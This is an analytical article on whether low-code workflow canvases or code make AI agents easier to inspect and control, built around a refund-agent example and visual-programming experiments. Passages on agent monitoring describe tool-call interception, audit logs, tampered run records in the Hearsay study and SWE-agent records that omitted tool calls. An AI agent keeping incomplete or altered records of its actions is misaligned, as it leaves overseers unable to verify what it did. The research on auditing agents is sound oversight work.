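# Modular low-code workflows and opaque code: which makes AI agents easier to inspect and control

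## Workflows, agents, low-code tools and code

An AI agent is software that uses a language model and tools, such as a database, a payment service or an email account, to carry out a task of several steps. Some people build agents in low-code tools, by connecting ready-made steps on a visual canvas, while others write code. Either way, the builder can set the order of the steps beforehand or let the model determine it during the run.

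Agents now answer customers, change records and move money, so whoever is responsible for an agent needs to know what it will do and be able to stop it. Advocates of low-code tools, among them Michael Berthold of the software company KNIME, argue that a visible graph of steps makes an agent easier to inspect and control than code does. Critics reply that large diagrams become unmanageable and that programmers have better tools for reviewing text. The dispute tends to mix two separate questions. One is whether someone drew the agent's logic as a diagram or wrote it as code, and the other is whether a designer fixed that logic in advance or the model chooses it during the run.

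### A language model with tools

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can't look up an order or pay anyone. To let it do such things, a developer adds to its input a list of functions it may call, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the function accepts). The model can then produce a structured request instead of an ordinary answer, such as a request to call the order lookup function with the number 4417. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next output based on that input.

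The model only makes requests, such as to look something up or make a payment. The surrounding program carries them out, and a developer can have that program refuse a request, record it, or hold it until a person agrees. Tool design can also prevent mistakes. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang report that their coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another directory. The mistakes stopped when they changed the tool to always require absolute paths.

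### Workflows and agent loops

The guide is better known for Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths that a developer has defined, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. LangChain, which makes the code library LangGraph, describes the distinction in very similar words in its documentation.

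Not everybody uses the terms this way. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, welcomed the definitions because most people who talk about "agents" assume that everyone shares whichever meaning they have picked. KNIME's *Agents*, a page of product documentation, defines an agent as "a workflow where a language model decides what to do next", which by Anthropic's definitions is close to a contradiction. It helps to use "agent" for the whole family and to have separate names for the two members:

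- An *agent* is any system that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task with tools. (Anthropic's term for this is "agentic system".)
- A *workflow* is a system in which the designer fixes the order and branching of the steps in advance. Some of the steps may call a language model, and such a step is a *model step*.
- An *agent loop* is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next tool call until it judges the task done. Developers usually add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

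A system's *control flow* is the order in which its steps run, including branches and repetitions. The designer determines the control flow in a workflow, while the model determines it in an agent loop.

The boundary between workflows and agents is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Anthropic counts routing as a workflow pattern. In routing, a model sorts customer messages into types such as general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and each type goes to its own process. The designer fixes the branches, but the model chooses which one each message takes. In another of Anthropic's workflow patterns, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and hands them to other models, which comes fairly close to an agent loop. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything", on which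 builders can choose a point. That seems right, and it means that asking who or what makes a particular decision, and when, is often more useful than asking whether a system is a workflow.

### How a low-code workflow runs

n8n is a widely documented example of a low-code tool: a platform for automating work across applications, with a canvas on which users place steps and join them up. Each step is a *node* and each connection an *edge*. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe four kinds of node. A trigger starts the run and supplies the first data, for instance when an email arrives or a scheduled hour comes round. Action nodes do something in another application, such as reading a row from a database or sending a message. Core nodes supply general functions: an If node sends data down one of two branches, a Switch node chooses among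 several, and a Code node holds a script that the user writes by hand. AI cluster nodes come in groups, with a root node that does the work and sub-nodes that equip it with a chat model, a memory, tools or a parser that forces the output into a set format.

Tang and colleagues' examples include a public workflow that checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes. A small model classifies each new message as high priority, an inquiry, a billing matter and so on. Each class has its own branch and prompt, so a billing message gets a reply confirming amounts, due dates and invoice numbers, while a high-priority one gets a short reply with clarifying questions. Further nodes attach the right label and save the reply as a draft in the original thread, where it stays until a person sends it.

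Such a graph has two kinds of edges, which a reader has to tell apart. Ordinary edges carry control and data: when one node finishes, the next starts work on its output. Edges between an AI root node and its sub-nodes carry configuration. For example, an agent node calls its attached chat model while the agent node itself is running. Tang and colleagues therefore had to build two graphs from each workflow, one for control and data flow and one for configuration.

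n8n saves every workflow on its canvas as a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data, which users can download, edit and load again. Mintlify's *Core Concepts*, a guide based on n8n's source code, lists the main fields as an identifier, a name, a flag for whether the workflow is active, a list of nodes and a list of connections. The file leaves out passwords, but n8n's *Export and import* warns that it contains the names of the user's credentials and may contain authentication headers pasted into a web request.

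The JSON file records more than the picture of the workflow. In the Gmail example, the 15-minute interval and many other settings appear only in the JSON. But the file can't show what happens when the workflow runs. Tang and colleagues point out that it shows whether a designer has attached a fallback branch to a model step, but not whether that branch ever runs on realistic input. For that, a reader needs an *execution trace*, the record of what the system did in one run, including its tool calls and intermediate results.

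Other canvases use much the same parts. OpenAI's *Node reference* describes agent, if/else and human-approval nodes for Agent Builder, which the company scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### One refund agent, built four ways

Suppose an online shop wants an agent for its refund mailbox. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, refunds up to $100 by itself, asks a person about larger refunds, and replies to the customer. The shop could build this agent in four ways.

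In the low-code graph, an email trigger starts the run. A model step reads the message and returns the order number and a reason. A database node fetches the order, and an If node tests whether the amount exceeds $100. If it doesn't, a payment node issues the refund. If it does, the workflow messages a member of staff and waits for an answer. If they approve, the run continues to the payment node; if they refuse, it skips that node. A second model step then drafts the reply, and an email node sends it. This design matches the advice in n8n's *Changelog*, which recommends a plain If node for any fixed rule about an amount and keeps models for judgements about unstructured text. The model therefore doesn't control the limit, but if it misread the order number, the If node would still apply the limit to the wrong amount.

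**The coded graph.** A programmer writes the same steps, in the same order, with a library such as LangGraph. LangChain has a walkthrough for a very similar agent that handles customer-support email. Each node is a Python function that takes a shared record of the case (the "state"), does one piece of work and returns its changes to the record. The programmer declares a fixed edge where the next node is always the same. Where the next node depends on a result, the function returns that node's name along with its changes, and the programmer lists the permitted destinations in the function's signature. A node that needs human input calls `interrupt()`, which saves the state and pauses the run.

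When the person answers, LangGraph reruns the interrupted node from the beginning. If the shop's programmer put the payment call before `interrupt()` in the same node, the workflow would pay the customer before anybody had approved the payment, then pay again when the node reran, unless the payment service caught the duplicate.

In an agent loop, the developer writes a prompt and supplies four tools: look up an order, issue a refund, ask a member of staff, and send an email. The prompt explains the job and states the $100 refund limit, but it doesn't set the order of steps. For a simple complaint, the model will probably look up the order, refund it and reply. For an email that mentions two orders, it might look up both or write back to ask which one the customer means. Anthropic describes such systems as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and the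 program around the model can be very short. In this basic form, the limit is an instruction to the model. If the developer also builds it into the refund tool, the program enforces it whatever the model requests.

In the **script-writing agent**, the model receives the email and a description of the shop's programming interfaces, then writes a new script to handle the request. The surrounding program runs the script, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes away from other systems. Coding assistants that run the code they generate already work this way. An email about two orders of $70 each might produce a script that refunds both in turn. Because the model writes a new script for each customer, it may apply the $100 limit to each order one day and to the whole email the next. In the low-code and coded graphs, the designer settled how the limit applies, perhaps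 without noticing, by providing a field for only one order number.

### Drawn or written, fixed or chosen

The low-code graph and the coded graph have the same steps, the same branches and the same rule about money, and differ only in notation. A programmer wrote both the coded graph and the agent loop in a text editor, perhaps with the same library, but the designer fixed the order of the steps in the coded graph, whereas the model chooses it during the run in the agent loop.

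Low-code and code differ in how a system is represented, while workflows and agents differ in whether the order of steps is fixed in advance. A system's place in one distinction doesn't determine its place in the other. Comparing the low-code graph with the agent loop or the script-writing agent changes both things at once, so if the graph turns out to be easier to check, the comparison can't show whether the drawing or the fixed order helped.

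Notation is the less clear-cut of the two dimensions, because n8n workflows and LangChain graphs each have both a visual and a textual form. n8n's canvas is backed by a text file, and LangChain illustrates its Python graph with a diagram in which solid arrows are fixed edges and dashed arrows are routes that a node chooses at run time. The two differ in which form the builder edits and which a reviewer is likely to look at.

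The four builds don't include a low-code tool in which the model chooses the steps, but such tools exist. n8n released a preview of standalone agents on 21 September 2026. According to n8n's *Build and manage agents*, the builder picks a model, writes instructions and attaches tools, and the agent then repeats its loop until it produces a final response. The builder doesn't draw a graph, so an agent made with a low-code tool may have no diagram to inspect.

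Mixtures of workflows and agents are more common still. n8n's *AI Agent* describes a node that puts an entire agent loop inside one box of an ordinary workflow. The user attaches a chat model and at least one tool, and the agent decides which tools to call. Many public n8n workflows contain such a node. Tang and colleagues counted 3,435 links between an agent node and a tool in 6,003 workflows, though the number of workflows with an agent is smaller because an agent with four tools accounts for four links. Developers can also mix the two in code, and LangChain recommends custom graphs to those who want fixed logic in some nodes and agentic behaviour in others. An n8n agent can also use a whole workflow as a tool. The model then decides when the workflow runs, but the workflow runs exactly as its designer built it. The shop could put its $100 test in a workflow of that kind and give the agent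 loop no other way to pay.

A model can build a workflow without choosing its steps at run time. Since July 2026 n8n has offered an assistant that builds, tests and repairs a workflow from a plain-language description. n8n stresses that the result is a normal workflow on a visible canvas, which a person can open and edit before publishing it. The model writes the logic, as it does in the script-writing agent, but it does so before any customer's email arrives, and the same logic applies to every customer.

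### Three sources of opacity

People call an agent opaque when they can't see how it works. At least three different obstacles go by that name.

The source may be hard to read, even though the logic was written down before the run, because it is long, badly organised or in a language the reader doesn't know. Libraries can make this worse. Anthropic warns that agent frameworks often add layers that hide the underlying prompts and responses, and reports that wrong assumptions about the code beneath them are a common cause of customers' errors. Low-code tools can have the same problem, because many settings, prompts and scripts sit inside nodes and don't appear in the diagram.

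If the model chooses an agent's steps at run time, even a skilled reader cannot inspect the sequence beforehand. The prompt and list of tools show what the agent may do, but not the order or number of its actions.

The remaining obstacle is the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions, that are adjusted in training and used to compute the model's output. Nobody can read them as one reads an If node to find out why the model took a sarcastic email for a refund request. A complete execution trace doesn't explain this either, because for the model it records only the input and output.

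The four refund agents have these obstacles in different measure:

| Build | Source hard to read | Logic chosen at run time | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-code graph | For readers who see only the canvas and not the settings inside the nodes | No | In the two model steps |
| Coded graph | For anyone who doesn't read Python, and for others if the library hides the prompts | No | In the two model steps |
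| Agent loop | Seldom: a short program, a prompt and four tools | Yes, one tool call at a time | Behind every choice of action |
| Script-writing agent | Yes, and the source is new for every request | Yes, a whole script at a time | Behind every line of the script |

The agent loop may well have the most readable source code of the four, but a reader who understands all of it still can't predict what the agent will do with the next email. The script-writing agent writes out its complete logic before it acts, so a person or a program could in principle check the script first. But they would have to do this for every customer, after the agent writes the script and before the script runs.

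A better notation can help only with the first obstacle. The low-code graph avoids the second because its designer fixed the steps, and the coded graph avoids it equally well without a canvas. Some edits would bring the second obstacle back. If the shop replaced the If node, the approval step and the payment node with a single AI Agent node that had a refund tool, the canvas would look tidier, but the refund decision would move to run time.

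## The argument for workflows and what inspection requires

Michael Berthold argues for workflows in *3 risks hindering enterprise-ready AI*, a January 2026 opinion article in TechRadar. He has a financial interest in them as a co-founder of KNIME, which offers a free low-code tool for data work and sells Business Hub, a product organisations use to share and run what they build with it. He stepped down as chief executive that month, but KNIME announced that he would remain a shareholder and adviser. This doesn't make him wrong, but a company that makes low-code tools has little reason to ask whether a workflow written in Python would do just as well.

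### Three risks and three answers

Berthold's three risks all come from letting a language model plan the work. First, the agent follows no blueprint, so nobody can see why it acted as it did, and a team trying to explain an odd action has to rely on slow guesswork, which he calls "prompt forensics". Second, the agent is inconsistent. It can take different actions on the same task, some of them plausible but wrong, and often nothing limits what it may do. Third, it blurs the boundary between data and AI. In an ordinary business system, the IT department knows where the data is and which rules govern its use, whereas an agent mixes information, reasoning and action.

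His answers are auditability, guardrails and governance. A workflow is visual, so people can see each step and where it might fail, and colleagues with different technical skills can discuss it, "in contrast to a mess of SQL, Python, or other code". It acts as a guardrail by setting which data and tools the agent can reach. Once a company has approved a workflow, other departments can reuse it. For governance, the agent gets tools instead of direct access to data, so the company can monitor access and trace the source of the data in a result.

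*Data Aware Agentic AI* (2025), Berthold's keynote slides, illustrates the first answer with an imaginary conversation. An employee asks an agent to summarise new contracts. The agent reports 32 contracts worth about €2 million, and when the employee asks how it got there, it lists six steps, from fetching the contracts to drawing a donut chart. The employee still isn't sure and asks for the whole process, so the agent provides a workflow. This is better than a list because somebody can run the workflow again and compare the numbers. But the workflow explains the original answer only if the agent used it to produce that answer, rather than composing it afterwards.

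On a later slide, the agent reports that it also listed the salaries of the employees involved and added those of top executives, which nobody had asked for. Berthold would let the agent access data only through tools that people trust. In another set of slides, *Building Agents who Use – but don't Abuse – Your Data* (2025), he describes this as separating "deciding" from "doing". The agent still picks its tools dynamically, and people specify in advance only the work inside each tool. He therefore often recommends a mixture of agent and workflow, much like the refund agent loop that can pay only through a workflow containing the $100 test.

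### The argument as five premises

Berthold doesn't set out his argument in steps. A fair reconstruction needs roughly these premises:

1. The designer fixes the agent's logic before the run.
2. The people responsible for the agent can read that logic.
3. What runs matches what the designer drew or wrote.
4. A reader can tell from the workflow what goal the designer intended.
5. The agent causes side effects only through visible steps. (A *side effect* is any change a step makes outside its own returned result, such as a payment or a deleted file, whether anyone intended it or not.)

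The conclusion is that agents built this way are easier to inspect and control than agents in code.

All five premises describe workflows, but the conclusion compares workflows with agents written in code. The conclusion follows only if the premises hold less well for those agents, and three of the four refund agents are written in code.

| Premise | Low-code graph | Coded graph | Agent loop | Script-writing agent |
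|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logic fixed before the run | Yes | Yes | No | No: a new script after each email arrives |
| 2. Responsible people can read it | Perhaps, including non-programmers | If they read Python | They can read the prompt, but it contains no sequence of steps | If they read code, and do so for every customer |
| 3. What runs matches what is written | If the shop runs the version that people reviewed | On the same condition | For the program and its tools, but not for the order of actions | For each script, once it exists |
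| 4. Intended goal readable | In part, from node names and prompts | In part, from function names, prompts and comments | Yes, if the prompt describes the job honestly | In part, from the prompt and the script |
| 5. Side effects only through visible steps | If no node does more than it appears to | If no function does more than it appears to | Only through the four tools, in an unknown order | Through anything the script can reach |

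The two graphs differ clearly only in the row for premise 2. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) supports this reading, finding that Python libraries such as LangGraph and visual editors such as Flowise and Langflow all construct the same underlying graph of steps, connections and shared data. The developer fixes that graph when wiring the workflow, so a program can extract it from the source. Premises 1, 3 and 5 can therefore be as true of a coded graph as of a drawn one. Premise 4 depends on premise 2, because someone who can't read the logic will struggle to infer its purpose. In either notation, much of the purpose is expressed in names and prompts.

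Code doesn't guarantee a fixed order of steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes agents whose control flow is ordinary code, with a model called only where a step needs judgement. But the model's judgement can trigger another function that makes its own model calls, so the full set of calls is determined only during the run.

Berthold's comparison with code thus rests mostly on premise 2. His three risks are good reasons to prefer a fixed graph to an agent loop, but a coded graph reduces them too. KNIME's marketing barely accounts for this option. In a press release from April 2025, the company divided agent design into "blackbox prompt chains" and "code-heavy environments". The coded refund graph belongs in the second category and avoids most of the first's problems.

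### What makes an agent inspectable

An agent is *inspectable* when a given reader can correctly answer a given question about it, from a given record, with acceptable effort. Whether an agent is inspectable may therefore change if the reader, the question, the record or the acceptable effort changes.

Ease of inspection also depends on the reader. The shop's finance manager may understand the canvas but not the Python, while its programmer may find the Python quicker to read. Professional skill doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, one participant understood only the output and other "observable things", and another was unsure what the coding tool did internally.

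**The record** might be the canvas, the full definition with its settings and prompts, or an execution trace. Tang and colleagues discuss a workflow in which a model extracts fields such as a vendor and an amount due. The definition shows that these fields affect routing and database updates, and that duplicate detection and a database lookup come in between, but only a trace can show what the model extracted from a given document. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *NormCode*, arguing that an auditor should be able to trace exactly what each step received and did, and to distinguish the model's inferences from mechanical data handling.

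**The question** is the part people most often leave unstated. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a system carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data. Creel argues that a person can have any one without the others. Someone on the shop's staff may know the $100 rule without having seen the If node, and the programmer who built that node may not know that a model step misread an order number yesterday.

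In *Good Data Makes Good Agents* (2025), his slides for a talk in Amsterdam, Berthold holds that data workers need to understand what is done, not how. A diagram suits that need well, but a security reviewer has to ask how it is done, for instance whether the payment node retries after a timeout and pays twice. The interviews in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) show that people who build multi-agent systems also mean different things by transparency. Some wanted an interface showing how the agents communicate, some wanted help judging outputs, and one wanted an audit log for when things go wrong.

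**Effort** matters because almost any program is readable in principle. Creel notes that a person could print out a computer-aided proof and check it line by line, but for some long programs this would take more than a lifetime. Agent traces can have a milder form of the problem. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that reviewers who can see every event still have to reconstruct which actions and checks support a given conclusion. Access also doesn't ensure that anyone looks in the right place. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* cites Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used security software OpenSSL that went unnoticed in public source code for about two and a half years.

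### Before, during and after a run

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an inspector can learn at different times. Before deployment, an inspector can examine code and settings and might find that nothing logs outgoing emails or that a payment has no approval step, but can't see what the agent will do. During a run, a program can intercept actions, but only those that pass through it. Afterwards, an auditor can combine evidence from several systems, but can't recreate evidence that nobody captured.

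Speed doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to intercepting an agent's actions during a run. Nian and colleagues cite a system called Aegis that checks each tool call before it executes. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Because the attacks were prepared in advance, the test is weak evidence of how well Aegis would stop attackers who adapt.

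Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make it impossible to tell from a record whether a rule was followed, regardless of how many events the system logs. They call such a rule undecidable from the record. Suppose the shop's trace contains every email, order and payment, but no field for staff approval. Then nobody can determine from it whether the shop followed its rule about refunds above $100.

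Fixing the logic in advance lets reviewers do some of this work before the workflow runs. They can review the If node once for all later refunds, whereas reviewers of the agent loop have to wait for runs and inspect each one, or rely on limits in the tools. Both graphs still need later inspection because their model steps produce new output for each email.

### Understanding, verifying and controlling

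Berthold's article goes quickly from seeing an agent's steps to trusting and governing it. *Seeing without knowing* criticises discussions of algorithms for similarly equating the ability to see a system with knowing how it works and governing it. We therefore need to distinguish three abilities. *Understanding* an agent means being able to explain correctly what it does or did. *Verifying* a claim about it means checking that claim against evidence that doesn't simply repeat it. *Controlling* an agent means being able to prevent, stop or change what it does.

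*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could understand a coding agent's run from its record, and whether they could tell if the record was true. The researchers ran agents on 14 tasks, and the program around the model wrote a record of each run. Three language models reading these records correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. The researchers then made one careful change to each of 115 records. The model that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. These readers mostly understood the runs, but they couldn't reliably tell whether the records were true. They also couldn't control the runs, which had already ended.

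The same study gives an example of verification without understanding. The researchers kept a log, outside the agent's own program, of its messages to and from the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. A simple program compared this log with the agent's own record. On one set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The program did not interpret what any agent was trying to do, and it couldn't have stopped one. The log also didn't help the model readers understand more. On the main set of runs, it changed how often they named the fault by two percentage points or less. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the percentages may not carry over to office workflows, but the distinction between verifying a record and understanding it should.

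It is also possible to control an agent without being able to inspect it. If the refund agent loop starts paying out strange amounts, the manager can revoke its access to the payment service. This stops the payments at once, even if she doesn't know why the model made them and can't confirm which of the earlier ones were correct.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 mainly concern understanding, and premise 3 needs verification. Premise 5 makes control easier because people then know where to block side effects, but someone still has to add the block.

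### What would confirm or refute each premise

To test premise 1, an investigator could extract the graph from the workflow's definition and compare it with traces from many varied runs. If every trace follows a path through the graph, the premise holds for those runs. A tool call at a point the graph doesn't show refutes the premise for that agent. A tidy canvas isn't evidence for the premise, because one node may contain an entire agent loop.

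Testing premise 2 requires an experiment with people. A fair test would show the same logic to one group as a canvas and to a comparable group as code, ask both the same questions, and measure accuracy and time. The readers should be the people who would actually be responsible, not only programmers. If the canvas group does no better, the canvas loses its main advantage over code. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports a user study in which a purpose-built workflow language proved more interpretable than a popular framework. This is the right kind of comparison, but both options were ways of specifying agents in a language. Impressions are weaker evidence, because people can feel informed and still answer incorrectly. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), for example, participants found that a workflow view helped them know "what actions it can make".

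Testing premise 3 means checking whether the deployed version is the reviewed one and whether its actions match an independent log. The agent's own trace isn't enough. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, even though nobody had tampered with them. Even the full source code may not show what happened in a given case. An article on a London School of Economics blog gives the example of a computerised lottery: an expert can confirm that the software calls for a random draw, but nobody can confirm that the right person won without knowing the state of the computer at that moment. *Accountable Algorithms* makes the general point that an oversight authority has little assurance that the stated rules match the decisions users receive.

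To test premise 4, researchers could remove a workflow's title and documentation, ask readers what it is for, and compare their answers with the designer's stated purpose. Some test workflows should have a second purpose that the designer tried to hide. If readers recognise the stated purposes but miss the hidden ones, the premise holds only for designers readers already trust.

To test premise 5, one could run the agent in a sandbox, record every file change and outgoing message from outside the agent, and match each one to a visible step. A single unmatched change or message refutes the premise for that agent. If they all match, the result covers only the inputs tested and the channels the sandbox could observe.

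## Whether diagrams are easier to read and review than code

The second of the five premises in Berthold's argument is that the people responsible for an agent can read its logic, and this is where a canvas has its best chance of beating code. Psychologists studied much the same question in the 1980s and 1990s, when companies were selling languages in which programmers draw their programs. The experiments mostly didn't support enthusiasts' high expectations for these languages. *Evaluation Issues for Visual Programming Languages* quotes two researchers who in 1994 called pictures "abstract, instantly comprehensible, and universal".

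### LabVIEW against text

The best-known experiments used LabVIEW, a commercial language for laboratory work whose programs look like circuit diagrams. In *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Green and Petre (1992) complained that advocates of visual languages had paid little attention to earlier evidence that people struggled with them. They compared LabVIEW with text on one narrow task, working out how a set of conditions leads to an action.

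Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997), in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, describe how the original experiment worked and then repeat it. Green, Petre and a colleague had first tested five people with at least six months of LabVIEW and five to fifteen years of programming behind them. Each answered 16 questions about small invented rules, such as how to cook something depending on whether it is leafy, green, hairy or cold. The rules came in four notations:

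- *Nested if* (text) goes through the conditions in order, with indentation showing which depends on which.
- *Do-if* (text) lists each action, followed by the conditions that lead to it.
- *Boxes* (LabVIEW) nests the cases inside one another and displays one case at a time, so the reader has to click through the others.
- *Gates* (LabVIEW) runs wires from the conditions on the left, through symbols for AND, OR and NOT, to the actions on the right.

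Half the questions were *forward* questions, which give the conditions and ask for the action. The rest were *backward* questions, which give the action and ask which conditions produce it. For the refund agent, "What happens to a $140 refund?" is a forward question, and "When does the shop pay without asking anybody?" is a backward one.

People took twice as long to answer with visual notations as with text, according to *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, a review by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with five participants (p = 0.002). Green and Petre's 1992 paper added a group of electronics designers, who read circuit diagrams for a living. According to Arab's 2017 course slides, the paper concluded that the supposed advantages of graphics are illusory when the drawing contains "knots" that the text doesn't.

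Kiper and his co-authors repeated the test with nine experienced programmers who barely knew LabVIEW:

| Notation | Form | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Do-if | Text | 57 seconds |
| Nested if | Text | 67 seconds |
| Boxes | Diagram | 107 seconds |
| Gates | Diagram | 193 seconds |

These programmers had years of practice with text and almost none with the diagrams, so the table alone proves little. But the original participants knew LabVIEW, and they were still slower with it than with text. The researchers dropped a tenth programmer who had great trouble with some screens, particularly the graphical ones, and including him would probably have widened the gap.

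The participants most like the shop's finance manager were in a second experiment by Kiper and colleagues, which tested engineers, support staff and technical managers who didn't program for a living. They were also quicker with text than with diagrams. But the diagrams slowed them down proportionally less than they slowed the programmers, so there is some truth in the idea that diagrams suit non-programmers better than they suit programmers.

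### Which questions a notation suits

The LabVIEW experiment also tested the *match-mismatch hypothesis*, that people do best when a notation's structure matches the question they have to answer. In earlier work on text, nested ifs had helped with forward questions and do-ifs with backward ones. The two LabVIEW notations showed the same pattern, with boxes suiting forward questions and gates backward ones. But the effect was smaller than the researchers expected, and people still did worse with the diagrams than with text.

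For someone inspecting an agent, how well the notation suits the question may matter more than whether it is a diagram or text. The low-code refund graph runs forward from an email, branching towards an outcome, which is convenient for following one customer's case. An auditor more often starts from the payment and wants to know every way of reaching it. On the canvas she has to trace each path backwards from the payment node, and in the coded graph she has to find every function that names that node as a destination. A do-if line would show her all the conditions at once: *pay, if the amount is $100 or less, or if a member of staff approved*. Software could produce that line from either graph.

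The hypothesis has had mixed results with diagrams. Moher and colleagues (1993) reused the LabVIEW study's design and questions with Petri nets, diagrams that show a process as tokens moving between states. They drew three nets, one of them meant to suit forward questions, but people answered backward questions faster with all three. People were slower with two of the nets than with the equivalent text, and their speed with the third was not significantly different from their speed with text.

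Chattratichart and Kuljis suggest in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture* that a good layout helps readers trace backward through a diagram only when it fits on the screen. In their first experiment, 21 students read short forward-structured diagrams that rarely needed scrolling, and backward questions took no longer than forward ones. In their second, 60 students read longer diagrams that needed scrolling, and backward questions took longer in all five layouts. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. If it is right, a workflow could be easy to audit at ten nodes and hard to audit at forty, even with the same notation.

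### Where diagrams did better

Some studies favour diagrams. Scanlan (1989) gave programming students conditional logic as structured flowcharts or as pseudocode (informal, program-like text) and asked which conditions would trigger given actions. Students answered faster and more accurately with the flowcharts, for both simple and complicated rules. This is probably the most encouraging result for agent canvases, since many of them closely resemble flowcharts. But Blackwell and colleagues note that no study had found flowcharts better than text across the full range of programming work.

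*Visual Programming Languages and the Empirical Evidence For and Against* (Whitley, 1997) reviewed the field and reported a "noteworthy shortage of empirical evidence". In *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming* (2001), Whitley, Novick and Fisher taught part of LabVIEW to 31 computer science students in a 90-minute lecture, then tested them for 90 minutes. Fifteen students worked with LabVIEW's diagrams and sixteen with an equivalent text. The diagram group was faster and more accurate at finding an error in a program and at working out which operations could run in which order. On tracing problems, where students computed the output from given inputs, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the diagram group took longer.

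I think these results are mostly compatible with Green and Petre's, though they appear to contradict them. Tracing resembles the task in Green and Petre's LabVIEW experiments, and diagrams were slower for it too. Debugging and ordering are different tasks. The studies also compared diagrams with different kinds of text. Green and Petre used ordinary conditional statements, while Whitley and colleagues used a textual version of LabVIEW's own data-flow logic, which is not how most programmers write. A graph coded in Python lies somewhere between the two.

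In a field report by Baroth and Hartsough (1995), one team built a system in LabVIEW and another built the same system in C. After three months the LabVIEW team was far ahead, which Baroth and Hartsough attributed to better communication with customers, who were engineers and scientists used to circuit diagrams. Berthold makes a very similar point about colleagues with different skills discussing a workflow. However, LabVIEW also comes with a large library of ready-made components, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the diagrams or the components made the difference. The same doubt applies to low-code agent tools, because a prebuilt node for issuing refunds saves work, but so does a prebuilt Python function.

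### Reading diagrams is a learned skill

Green and Petre attributed much of the difficulty to readers. They watched novice LabVIEW programmers and expert electronics designers at work. The experts chose similar strategies for similar problems and used the way a diagram grouped related parts. The novices switched strategy mid-task and seemed not to notice the groupings. This kind of layout, called *secondary notation*, doesn't affect what the program does, but it shows trained readers which parts belong together. In *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995), Petre concluded that the difference between text and pictures matters less than how well a particular representation supports the conventions experts expect.

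Nobody knows much about what makes a person good at reading diagrams. Chattratichart and Kuljis gave students a path-finding test, but it didn't predict the students' results. Of eleven background factors, only an interest in construction toys such as Lego predicted them, and this finding came from 42 questionnaires, so it may well be due to chance.

A finance manager who opens an agent canvas for the first time is like the novices. She can read the labels, so she feels that she understands the diagram, but she doesn't yet know which of its features have meaning. If the designer placed the approval node beside the payment node, she may assume that every payment goes through approval, when only the edges determine that. A company can reduce this confusion by laying out all its workflows by the same rules and teaching people those rules, as engineering firms do with circuit drawings.

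### How far the experiments carry over

The evidence doesn't strongly favor either diagrams or code. Most comparisons are at least 25 years old, and there seems to be no recent replication or meta-analysis comparing visual and textual programs. Research on reading ordinary code is also unsettled. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) observes that results often contradict each other, and that most studies use short artificial programs and small groups of students.

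The programs in the experiments also had no prompts, calls to outside services or dependence on a model's output, all of which make agents difficult to review. LabVIEW shows the flow of data, while the main edges in n8n carry both control and data. In work by Good (1999) on that kind of difference, cited in Blackwell's review, control-flow diagrams helped novices follow a program's actions, and data-flow diagrams gave them a better idea of its overall function.

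The experiments rule out the general claim that people understand logic better because it is drawn as a diagram. Showing that a particular canvas helps a particular group of managers would require testing it with them. For the refund agent, I doubt the notation matters much, because a single If node is easy to follow in any form. The harder questions about that agent concern things the canvas doesn't show.

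### What a canvas leaves out

Suppose somebody opens the If node in the shop's low-code graph and changes the limit from $100 to $1,000. The limit is the most important number in the agent, but it is a setting inside the node, so the boxes and edges on the canvas look the same as before.

Similarly, the canvas doesn't show the Gmail workflow's 15-minute interval, and Tang and colleagues also had to read the JSON to find out whether a workflow retries a failed step. In an agent, much of the logic is in the prompts and scripts inside nodes. For example, the prompt for the refund agent's first model step includes a sentence defining what counts as a reason for a refund, and that sentence may matter more than any edge on the canvas.

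Green's *cognitive dimensions*, a vocabulary for comparing notations, include a related problem called a *hidden dependency*, which is a link between two parts that isn't fully visible from both. Suppose the shop's email node inserts the order number that the first model step extracted, several nodes earlier. A change to the model step can then break the email. A reader can see the link by opening the email node, but has no particular reason to do so while working on the model step.

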